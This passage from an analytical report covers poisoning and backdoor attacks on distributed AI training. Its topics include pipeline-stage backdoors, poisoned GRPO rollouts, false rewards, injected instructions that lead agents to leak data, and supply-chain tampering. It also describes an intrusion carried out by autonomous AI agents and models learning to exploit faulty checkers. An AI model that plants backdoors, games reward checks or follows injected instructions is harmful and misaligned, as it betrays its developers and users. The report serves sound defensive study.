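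The tests also limited how far attackers worked together. SENTINEL handled up to 60% of the malicious machines acting at once, but above that share it wrongly flagged many more honest machines. In longer runs of 30,000 steps, it caught 86 to 92% of the malicious machines. Half the machines in each attacked stage were malicious in those runs, but only one attacked at a time, and real attackers who control several machines would have little reason to take turns.

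The most realistic test ran SWARM for 2,500 steps on 128 separate rented machines, with compressed activations like those developed by Ramasinghe and colleagues. Training progressed normally and SENTINEL flagged no honest machines, but it caught only two thirds of the attackers under a mixture of activation and gradient attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the misses to attacks that were too weak to disrupt training.

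### The honest machines SENTINEL needs

SENTINEL depends on several groups of machines being honest, including the verifiers, which see and can replace everything that passes between stages. Verifiers need no graphics chips, and Dolatabadi and colleagues price one at about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains. But even in a run open to strangers, everyone has to trust whoever operates the verifiers.

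The participants holding the first and last stages must also be honest. The first stage handles the text and the last computes the loss, so an attacker at either end could falsify the training data or the correct answers before they reached any verifier. In the experiments, honest participants always held the first layer and the last two.

The running averages also need to start while only honest machines are taking part. In the main experiment, this period lasted for the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the operator run one complete pipeline itself, wait for training to stabilize, and then let the public add seven more copies of the pipeline. The operator would then own 12.5% of the machines and have a reserve when volunteers leave. A project that can't afford one complete pipeline couldn't use this approach.

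Finally, fewer than half the machines at every stage may be malicious. An attacker who could choose where to join would put all its machines in one stage, so the operator should assign places at random. For $p$ stages with $d$ machines each, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that every stage keeps an honest majority with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the total number of malicious machines $b$ satisfies

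$$b \le \frac{dp}{2} - p\sqrt{\frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{p}{\epsilon}}$$

With 16 stages of 100 machines and a 5% risk of failure, the formula allows 528 attackers among 1,600 machines, or about a third. With eight machines per stage, as in the main experiment, the result is negative, so the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is cautious, but random placement is still risky with stages this small. If 32 attackers take random places among 128 machines in 16 stages, the chance that at least one stage has four or more attackers among its eight machines is over 80%. The experiment avoided this by fixing the number of attackers in each stage.

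Random assignment therefore protects large runs well but small runs poorly. It also works only if the operator can limit how many machines an attacker registers, so it depends on a defense against Sybil attacks.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

All the attacks so far in this section try to spoil training. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, describe what they believe is the first backdoor planted through a pipeline. This attacker wants training to succeed, because a failed model would never reach users.

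The researchers split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage. It never saw the model's input or output text and could not influence the choice of training data. It aimed to make the finished model answer harmful requests, such as requests for help making malware, whenever the user added a particular word.

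Ersoy and colleagues tested the backdoored model on harmful requests that the attacker hadn't used to prepare the attack, and had another model judge whether each answer was safe. Without an attack, the fine-tuned model answered 80% of the requests safely. With the backdoor's trigger, that share fell to 6%. The model's loss on finance conversations hardly changed.

Controlling one stage is enough for the attack because all the text passes through it. The activations that reach the second stage still carry information about each word, including the trigger, and the later layers work from that stage's output. The attacker also doesn't have to teach the model much. A model that refuses to explain how to make malware may still have learned about malware during pre-training, so the altered layers probably only need to recognise the trigger and steer the later layers away from a refusal.

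The attacker could do this without seeing the text because the project was fine-tuning a public model. It could download the whole model beforehand and work out how to change its own layers while keeping all the others fixed. During the real run, it gradually mixed this change into the layers it held. Dai and colleagues' attack on private text relied on a public starting model in the same way.

Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, using examples of proper responses to harmful requests. The backdoor still worked in more than 60% of cases, although the training removed a cruder version in which the attacker had made its whole change at the beginning. The safety training adjusted the weights in steps a tenth as large as those in the fine-tuning, so stronger training might have removed more of the backdoor.

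The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but the conditions favored the attacker. It used one small model and one fine-tuning dataset, nobody was checking the machines, and the attacker knew which layers it would get. Ersoy and colleagues note that an attacker without this knowledge could prepare a separate change for each likely split of the model, though this would take more resources. They expect the attack to work with reinforcement learning too, but tested only fine-tuning on worked examples.

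The attacker also held a quarter of the model's layers, and no other machine held the same ones. In the 4-billion-parameter SENTINEL test, each stage was a single layer, and eight machines held copies of it. An attacker there would hold less of the model, and the other seven machines' updates would dilute its changes. Ersoy and colleagues didn't test how much harder this would make the attack.

### Whether a monitor would notice the backdoor

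Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to stop attackers from disrupting training, and they list backdoors among the threats it doesn't cover. They judge success mainly by whether the loss stays close to that of an honest run. The run in which Ersoy and colleagues planted their backdoor would count as a success by that standard.

SENTINEL's measurements may also fail to reveal the backdoor. The backdoored stage does its calculations correctly, but with altered weights, and on text without the trigger its output may differ very little from that of an honest stage. If each stage has only one machine, as in the backdoor experiment, the verifier's running average would consist of the attacker's own earlier output, so it would shift along with a gradual change.

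Machines that hold the same stage repeatedly average their weight updates. If the attacker's change gets into that average, all of them will carry the backdoor, and the verifier will have no clean copy left for comparison. Robust aggregation could help here because the updates apply to the same weights. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and found that training still worked, but the attackers they tested were only trying to disrupt training.

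A limited search found no published monitor shown to detect this backdoor, and Ersoy and colleagues leave defences to future work. Repeating the stage's computation is promising if the checker keeps its own copy of the weights and updates it independently, because the attacker's secret change would then produce a mismatch. A checker that accepted the attacker's current weights would find every calculation correct. Lu and colleagues' design keeps the two copies identical throughout training, so it might expose the attack, but they tested it only against reversed activations.

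## Poisoned experience in distributed reinforcement learning

In the arrangement closest to how developers train agents, participants send rollouts as text, and training reinforces the ones that score well. A compromised participant can only supply examples of behavior it wants the model to copy. It can't propose a change to the weights, so it can't use the attacks on averaging described earlier.

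Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that this can be enough. One dishonest participant out of four got the other three participants' models to repeat a planted sentence, make false calculations and load an attacker's software. Two of the researchers later worked on the pipeline backdoor described in the previous section.

### One score for every token

Blagoev and colleagues attacked GRPO, the algorithm that INTELLECT-2 used, which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. The reward is usually 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

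$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If only one of the four is correct, its advantage is +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one.

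Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the answer gets the same advantage, because the algorithm can't determine which words made the answer correct. If a correct answer with an advantage of +1 contains an irrelevant phrase, that phrase gets +1 too. This usually does little harm, since the phrase will appear in both correct and incorrect answers and the effects roughly cancel. An attacker can prevent this cancellation by making sure that the phrase appears only in correct answers.

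A small share of the answers is enough to have a large effect. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the group is poisoned but correct, and all the other answers are wrong. Each poisoned answer then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, and multiplying this by their share of the group gives their combined influence:

$$f\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} = \sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

When poisoned answers receive a reward of 1 and honest answers receive 0, the standard deviation of rewards within a group is highest, at 0.5, if half the answers are poisoned. It is still 0.4 if only a fifth are poisoned. If the honest answers are all correct as well, every answer receives the same reward and the group provides no training signal, so the attack works best on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

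### Swarms that share their answers

SAPO (Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization), from the company Gensyn, is a working system for sharing rollouts without a central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes how each participant trains its own model and broadcasts some of its questions, along with the correct answers and its model's attempts. Other participants choose from this pool, score the attempts themselves and train on them together with their own. Because participants exchange only text, their models can differ in size and design.

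In a test with eight models of 0.5 billion parameters each, the total reward was 562 when each model trained alone and 1,093 when half of its training material came from the others. When three quarters came from the others, the total was 946 and performance swung up and down. Amico and colleagues think this was partly because good models were learning from the answers of worse ones. In a later public demonstration with thousands of volunteers, one small model again did better with sharing, but a newer model of similar size did about as well alone.

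The controlled test had no attackers, but it showed how quickly a behavior can spread. Amico and colleagues at first gave models an extra reward for formatting their answers correctly, but soon dropped it because correct formatting spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. A planted phrase attached to correct answers could spread in the same way. The researchers write that trust "cannot be assumed" in large swarms and suggest that participants filter what they receive.

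### One dishonest participant in four

Blagoev and colleagues used four copies of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, three honest and one malicious. The models solved school-level maths problems, either in words or by writing a short Python program. In each round they produced 12 answers to each of 32 prompts, and every participant trained on all the answers. The percentages in the table are the share of the honest participants' answers that contained the planted behavior, averaged over five runs of 100 rounds.

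| What the attacker planted | Result with no defence | With a check on token probabilities | With a 14-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence | Almost 100% after about 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| False arithmetic | About 90% | Not stopped | Spread until about round 50, then faded |
| Use of the attacker's code library | Just over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | Answers more than twice as long | Not stopped | Not stopped |

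For the false arithmetic, the attacker submitted solutions in which 2 and 2 made 5. In one, the milk on a shopping list cost 2 × $2 = $5, but the next line used the correct $4, so the final answer was right and earned the full reward. The honest models learned the error without the correction and began to carry the 5 through to a wrong total. Their accuracy dropped on test questions that needed this calculation.

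The code library matters most for agents, because many agents run the programs they write. An attacker could keep the library harmless during training and add malicious code after the model's release, so inspecting it during training would reveal nothing. This attack had the lowest success rate, partly because many of the problems didn't need the library.

The attacker repeatedly queried the model being trained and submitted the longest answers that still earned the full reward. Long answers make the model more expensive to run without making it wrong.

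Blagoev and colleagues tested two attacks while keeping the correct answers secret from participants, and the secrecy didn't help. The attacker had the model solve each problem several times and assumed that the most common result was correct.

The experiment's conditions favored the attacker. The honest models had no earlier training on these tasks and at first produced mostly gibberish, so the attacker's polished solutions were among the few that earned a reward. With 3-billion-parameter models, which gave better answers from the start, most of the attacks took longer to work. In a run like INTELLECT-2, which started from a well-trained model, poisoned answers would probably have to compete with many correct honest ones. The honest models' rewards also dropped markedly during the code-library attack and slightly during the planted-sentence attack, which might have alerted an operator.

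### Who chooses the prompts

In some systems, all participants answer the same prompts, and each contributes a few answers to every group. In others, each participant picks its own prompts and writes the whole group of answers for them. Blagoev and colleagues found that the second arrangement is much easier to attack when few participants are malicious. The planted sentence failed to spread under shared prompts once the attacker's share became very small, but when participants picked their own prompts, the false arithmetic spread almost as well at low shares as at high ones.

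The advantage formula compares each answer with the others in its group, so a participant that writes the whole group also controls what its poisoned answers are compared with. Honest participants can't add correct answers that lack the planted text. The attacker can also choose questions that suit the attack. The false arithmetic attack only works on problems that naturally involve adding or multiplying two twos, so it was the only attack that couldn't be run with common prompts.

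An operator can therefore make attacks harder by assigning the prompts and dividing the answers to each one among several participants. This defence is only partial, because at a 25% share the planted sentence and the code library still spread with common prompts, and the long-answer attack did more damage with common prompts than with participants' own prompts.

Participants who contribute prompts can also poison them. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added about 200 poisoned prompts to an ordinary, centrally run training set, without changing the program that computed the rewards. The trained models answered harmful requests far more often when a trigger was present. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) correctly calls GRPO "essentially robust" to poisoned preference labels when one trusted party runs the training, because GRPO doesn't use such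 labels. But Guo and colleagues' results show that attackers can poison the prompts instead.

### Filtering the answers

Discarding unusual answers, as robust aggregation does with unusual updates, would be a poor defence because correct answers are also unusual early in training, and the model needs them to improve. Blagoev and colleagues also tried a common addition to GRPO that penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. It barely slowed the spread of the planted sentence, and it made honest training worse.

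Their first working defence applies when all participants hold the same weights. Each one runs a received answer through its own copy of the model and rejects it unless every token was among the 50 most likely at that point. This takes far less computing than writing the answer did. The check stopped the planted sentence and the code library, because the model would hardly ever have started an answer that way. It didn't stop the false arithmetic, probably because "5" is plausible enough after "2 + 2 =" to be among the top 50 tokens. It couldn't stop the long answers either, because the model had written them itself.

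The check does not work in a swarm like SAPO, where participants have different models, because an answer that is unlikely under one model may be normal for another. If the models are identical, participants could also reproduce each answer exactly, which a later section covers.

The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge. The judge checks each answer step by step, writes a short criticism and decides whether to accept the answer. A rejected answer gets a reward of zero, even if its final result is correct. Blagoev and colleagues tested several judges on two kinds of poisoned answers, with 100 of each, and on the worked solutions that came with the maths problems.

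| Judge | False arithmetic accepted | Planted sentence accepted | Good honest answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion parameters, no written criticism | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion parameters | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge was the best at catching poisoned answers, but it also rejected a quarter of the good ones. The largest judge was much more accurate about the mathematics, but its output often didn't mention the irrelevant sentence. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore text unrelated to it. If so, an operator can't expect to solve the problem just by using a larger judge.

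Having each model judge the answers it received didn't work. The models were rewarded only for answers, not for judging them correctly, and they ended up accepting every answer.

None of these attacks was designed to get past a defence. An attacker who knew about the judge could add text to mislead it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward checkers, describes one study in which single symbols or stock opening phrases made a 70-billion-parameter judge accept wrong answers about 81% of the time on average, although a stronger model did so only 6% of the time. In Blagoev and colleagues' design, the judge's verdict is also part of the reward, so honest models might learn the same tricks by accident. Limiting answer length is the obvious response to the long-answer attack, but the right limit depends on the task, and agents' tasks vary a lot in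 length.

### False rewards

A participant that computes rewards can do damage without poisoning any text. In ECHO-2, remote workers return each response together with its reward. A dishonest worker could give 0 to the right answers and 1 to the wrong ones, which would reverse the advantages in the four-answer example to −1, −1, +1 and +1. The trainer can prevent this by recomputing the rewards from the text, which takes little compute for a maths problem with a known answer. SAPO's participants score responses themselves, but the sender supplies the correct answer along with the question. A receiver that didn't work out the answer independently might reward whatever the sender wanted.

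Random errors in rewards do less harm than one might expect. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by roughly the factor

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If one participant in four reversed all its rewards, both shares would be 0.25 and $J$ would be 0.5, so the model would still learn, but at about half the speed. A judge that rejected a random quarter of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones would leave $J$ at 0.75. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of about the same size collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

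Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% for one trained with an accurate checker. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result with another flawed checker. Training with GRPO raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

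An attacker would therefore do better to reward one particular behavior than to reverse rewards at random. It is less clear whether a single participant in a shared run could do this. When a false reward in the "python" type of experiment was given only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, and the other participants' scores would usually outweigh those of a participant that scores a quarter of the rollouts. The studies in the survey looked at faulty checkers, not malicious participants.

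The danger is clearest when one party controls all the rewards. Some companies now offer reinforcement learning as a service, where the customer provides the tasks and reward function, and the company trains the model. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used one such service, Tinker, to train an open 20-billion-parameter model with a reward that favored harmful answers. The model's harmfulness score on one standard test rose from 0.25 to 79.2, and they estimate that such an attack can cost as little as $20. They call the attack agentic, but the Tinker test used a dataset of harmful questions, not multi-step tasks.

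A customer who does this corrupts only their own copy, whereas in a shared run the damage would affect everyone. The defence could be useful in both cases. The service mixes some plainly harmful answers with the model's own before sending them to the customer for scoring. If the harmful answers score higher on average, the service reverses the rewards so that training pushes the model away from them.

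Huang and colleagues also tested a customer who knew about the trap and gave zero to any answer that looked like bait. This customer often gave zero to the model's own harmful answers by mistake, which spoiled the training signal the customer was trying to send. The customer escaped detection at most about 30% of the time. An operator of a distributed run could likewise test participants' scoring by mixing in answers whose correct reward the operator already knows.

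### Rollouts with tools and environments

A limited search of research papers, including those from 2026, found no experiment in which a participant poisoned the shared rollouts of a multi-step agent. The results above come from models that wrote one answer at a time. An agent's rollouts should have the same weakness, because standard GRPO gives every action in a chain the same advantage. If an agent books a trip correctly and also sends the traveller's details to a stranger, a reward that checks only the booking will reinforce both actions.

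The closest evidence comes from agents that one developer trained centrally by imitation. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studies a common method in which a strong "teacher" agent carries out tasks and a smaller "student" model learns from the records. The attacker controlled only part of the environment, such as a tool or a web page, and couldn't edit the records directly. Through that part, the attacker gave the teacher instructions to send private information to an outside server. When the teacher obeyed, the record of its mistake became a training example for the student.

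When 5% of the records for customer-service tasks were poisoned this way, the student later leaked information in every test where the same text appeared. For web-browsing tasks, 2.3% of the records were poisoned, and the student leaked information in 92% of tests. Students without the poisoned training leaked information in only 17% and 41% of tests with the same text, respectively. The poisoned customer-service agent also completed 44% of its tasks, up from 23% before any of this training, so the developer would have had reason to be pleased with it.

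A rollout worker in a distributed run could be in a stronger position than this attacker, because it might run the whole environment on its own machine. It could let the real model choose every action and falsify only the tool outputs. A check on token probabilities would not detect this, because the model wrote every token the check covers. The trainer could instead host the environment and have workers send it only the agent's actions, but every tool call would then have to travel over the network, and the trainer would pay to run thousands of environments.

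Recomputing the reward is also harder for agent tasks. The trainer can check a maths answer from the text alone, but checking whether an agent cancelled an order requires a database that may exist only on the worker's machine. Even a check that is run honestly may accept bad work. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an attacker looked for incorrect solutions that would pass the official tests for real software problems, and found one for 28.5% of the problems sampled.

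Judge models weren't reliable on agents' records either. Boisvert and colleagues tested four models designed to flag unsafe content. The best caught 69% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms, but only 10% of the poisoned customer-service records. The researchers estimate that the records left after filtering would still have been enough to plant the backdoor.

Later honest training may not remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues put poisoned records directly into an agent's training data, then trained the agent further with GRPO on 200 clean customer-service tasks. The agent's task success rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the backdoor still worked 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% before. The trigger never appeared in the clean tasks, so the agent was never penalised for responding to it. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' federated learning experiments, however, honest participants'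 training gradually weakened the backdoor. The GRPO run was short, and a longer one on more varied tasks might have weakened the backdoor more.

### Ratings from users' devices

Agents on phones or home robots can also provide a simpler form of experience when users rate the agent's actions and the maker trains on the ratings. Users can take part without breaking into anything, but they can only prompt the model and rate its answers, not write them. *FDI*, a 2024 paper on code-writing tools, described an attack through this channel.

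*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a single user could change a model only by voting on its responses. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a true statement and sometimes a false one, and upvotes only the false one. Training on a few hundred such votes made 7-billion-parameter models repeat invented facts and fake financial news, and write insecure code, without noticeably reducing their general abilities.

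The feedback in these experiments was simulated, and the models were chatbots, not agents. The attacker also supplied a large share of the training examples, such as 200 of the 2,000 in the test with invented facts, which one user of a popular product could hardly do. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, a few hundred votes could still be enough in a much larger dataset. A maker could limit how many ratings it accepts from each account or device, and an attacker would then need many accounts, as in any other Sybil attack.

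## Tampering with the software, data and models that all participants share

An attacker can change the result of a training run without taking part in it. Before the first update, participants install the same packages, download the same starting model and receive shares of the same dataset. Supply-chain tampering means altering one of these components before others use it without knowing it has been changed. Honest participants can dilute or outvote a compromised participant, but a tampered component reaches every machine that installs it, including their own.

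Neither averaging nor rules that ignore outliers protect against this kind of tampering. Suppose five honest participants would propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to a weight, but a package they all use secretly adds 0.5 to each result. The server receives 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6. The mean, median and trimmed mean are all 1.5, and Krum also picks 1.5. No participant stands out, because they are all wrong in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that the filters also failed once most participants had contaminated data.

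Defenders can check a shared package or dataset more easily than a participant's update, because it is a fixed file that many people can examine before the run starts. An update is new in every round, and nobody knows beforehand what it should be. If someone finds a fault in a shared file, replacing the file removes the fault for everyone, although a model already trained with it may keep the damage.

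### What an attacker can alter during a run

A hypothetical company adapts an open model for its 5,000 warehouse robots, training it partly in simulated warehouses and partly by federated learning on the robots themselves. The table covers the training run from the first download to the finished update.

| Component | What an altered copy could do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Carry a backdoor into every later version | All participants, at the start |
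| Dataset | Teach the model a hidden behavior | Every machine that trains on it |
| Task environments and reward code | Reward the wrong behavior | All rollout workers, and often the trainer |
| Software packages | Steal credentials or change calculations | Every machine that installs them |
| Model or dataset files that run code | Take over the machine that opens them | Anyone who loads them |
| Checkpoints | Replace the weights partway through | Machines that join late or restart |
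| Update channel | Install the attacker's model or software | The whole fleet |
| Firmware | Hide from the operating system and survive a reinstallation | Devices of the same make |

The trainer checks for workers that report false rewards by recomputing each reward. If the reward code itself were altered, this check would fail, because the trainer would run the same code and get the same false result. A faulty checker, such as the one that accepted any answer containing "python", could ruin the model even if every machine ran the code and reported the results correctly.

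A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimiser's running averages, from which training can resume after a crash. In a run like Covenant-72B, participants who joined at the start have their own copies of the weights and can notice if a published checkpoint differs, but a newcomer has nothing to compare it with. If the whole run has to restart from an altered checkpoint, every participant loads the attacker's version.

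### How much of a dataset an attacker has to control

Anyone who publishes text on the web can try to poison a dataset without breaking into any system. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the data.

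The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models had more clean text to dilute the poison. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

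With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The trigger raised the perplexity of their output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was enough to make the text visibly worse. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. That model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, yet it was no harder to poison. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution.

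Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior an attacker could plant in a model. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training, while a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after fine-tuning. A backdoor that makes an agent leak files in certain situations would be more complicated, and the researchers leave open whether it would need more poisoned documents.

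The researchers also tested two other behaviors. They resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. In both cases, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

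The largest gap in the evidence is what happens after pre-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives realistic safety training. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a finished model. Earlier work they cite found that gibberish backdoors did survive, but it used models of at most 7 billion parameters and trained the larger ones on less data than usual for their size.

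Getting 250 documents into a dataset looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pre-training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share needed for the 13-billion-parameter model. Covenant-72B was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, and 250 documents of the same length would make up about 0.00004% of them. But Covenant-72B is more than five times larger than any model in the study.

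Distributed training could make this attack easier or harder. If an operator divides a poisoned dataset at random among 20 participants, each gets 12 or 13 of the 250 poisoned documents, and no participant's update looks unusual. But Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to be trained on the poison in a certain number of successive steps. Participants who train separately and then average their results take many of those steps in parallel, so such a run might need more poisoned documents. The study covered only ordinary training, which updates a single copy of the weights.

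### Altered copies of open models

An attacker can also fine-tune a public model and upload the result for others to build on. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, demonstrated this kind of attack in 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first fine-tuned an open-weight model so that it swapped JavaScript coding conventions even when she told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to plant a backdoor that made the model reliably write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise.

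Digital Trends doesn't name the model or report a success rate, so it's hard to judge how reliable the backdoor was. The attacker in the demonstration also controlled the fine-tuning, as someone who uploads a malicious copy would. This is much easier than getting ten examples into another developer's training data and hoping they have the same effect. Everyone who downloaded the original model from its developer still got an unchanged version.

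In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada planted a backdoor in five open-weight models with different designs by adding a small set of weights to each. The models misbehaved only when working on files from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, so a developer who tested one on any other project would have had no obvious reason to suspect it. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

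Altered copies of models are already common, though most have nothing to do with backdoors. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The term means that somebody has changed the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and people have downloaded some of them millions of times. Anyone who downloads one expects its weights to differ from the original, so the difference wouldn't reveal that the uploader had also added a backdoor.

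There is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model, according to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware because a good backdoor would be hard to find.

### Files that run code when someone opens them

Microsoft distinguishes these backdoors from malware hidden in a model's files. The backdoors are in the weights and affect what the model does after deployment, while the malware can take over a computer as soon as somebody loads the model, whatever the weights contain.

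Some model file formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded. Pickle, Python's traditional format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Safer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a program loading the file has no instructions to follow.

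Models with weights in a safe format can still be dangerous, because many come with their own Python code. A model with an unusual design may need that code to run at all, so loading tools let users approve it. Users who approve it are running a stranger's program. An operator can read the code first, or load the model on a machine without credentials or network access.

Isolation won't stop code that interferes with training. Malicious code supplied with a model could make the model memorise passwords or identity numbers from the private data that a hospital uses to fine-tune it. The code wouldn't need to send anything over the network, because the attacker could extract the secrets later by querying the finished model. In a federation, every hospital would run the same code, and keeping patient records on site wouldn't protect the data in them.

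### Break-ins at platforms, packages and clusters

Datasets can run code too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacker broke in during July 2026 with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system. One was a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and the other involved a template in a dataset's configuration. The attacker used them to run code on one processing machine, then gained wider control of the server, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

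An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack, and Hugging Face's log of the agents' actions contained more than 17,000 events. The company didn't know at first which model had powered the agents. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had been involved (Fortune, 2026).

The attacker got into some internal datasets and obtained several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and found its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) clean when it checked them. The known damage was to machines and secrets, and nobody has shown that the attack altered anyone's training. Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure whether the stolen credentials would have allowed the attacker to replace public models. An attacker who could do that could have reached every project that downloaded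 the latest version without checking it.

A package compromise in December 2024 reached machine-learning developers more directly. Attackers interfered with the automated system that builds Ultralytics, a popular Python package for computer vision, and added a cryptocurrency miner to the version that people downloaded. The miner did not appear in the project's public source code. It had access to machines that people used for training, but its known purpose was to earn money for the attackers using the victims' processors, not to change models.

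Attackers have also exploited Ray, a program that divides machine-learning work among a cluster of computers. Ray's developers designed it for private networks, and its interface for submitting jobs didn't require a password by default. Some operators left that interface open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been taking over these exposed clusters for months to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials, and in November 2025 it described a new campaign that spread from one cluster to another. The attackers got in through the operators' settings and didn't need to tamper with Ray itself.

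Someone who can submit jobs to a Ray cluster may be able to change the training code or saved weights on all its machines. Oligo warned of this, but the attacks it documented involved cryptocurrency mining and theft. Criminals can sell stolen credentials and computing power immediately, whereas a poisoned model is valuable to them only after somebody deploys it. Operators also notice mining because it keeps processors busy, but they might not notice an altered checkpoint for years. The lack of known attacks on training is therefore probably due more to criminals' priorities than to how well operators protect their clusters.

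### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash is a type of checksum, often 256 bits long. Changing one weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and for modern hash functions nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can "pin" an approved file by writing its hash into the training configuration. Each participant then computes the hash of the file it downloads and does not start training if the hashes differ.

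Pinning a model by its hash would protect a run from most malicious copies. The flyingpenguin security blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so users who pinned the official release aren't affected. But the hash has to come from somewhere the attacker can't change. If the model and its hash are on the same web page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

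A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who takes over a download server can replace the file but can't produce a valid signature for the altered version. This protection fails if the attacker steals the key, or breaks into the publisher's system and has it sign the altered file.

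Neither method shows that the model inside the file is clean. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents and released it with a backdoor, the developer's signature would still be genuine and every participant's hash would still match.

A provenance record is a signed list of what went into a file, such as the base model, the dataset version, the training code and the system that ran it. If someone later discovers a dataset was contaminated, an operator with these records can find every model that used it. For a distributed run, the record would also have to include which participants contributed to which rounds, and it would be harder to keep when hundreds of machines join and leave.

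A provenance record is only as trustworthy as the system that writes it. The first malicious versions of Ultralytics had valid records because they came from the project's own build system, which the attackers had manipulated to add the miner. The records later helped investigators work out what had happened.

### Rebuilding a model to check it

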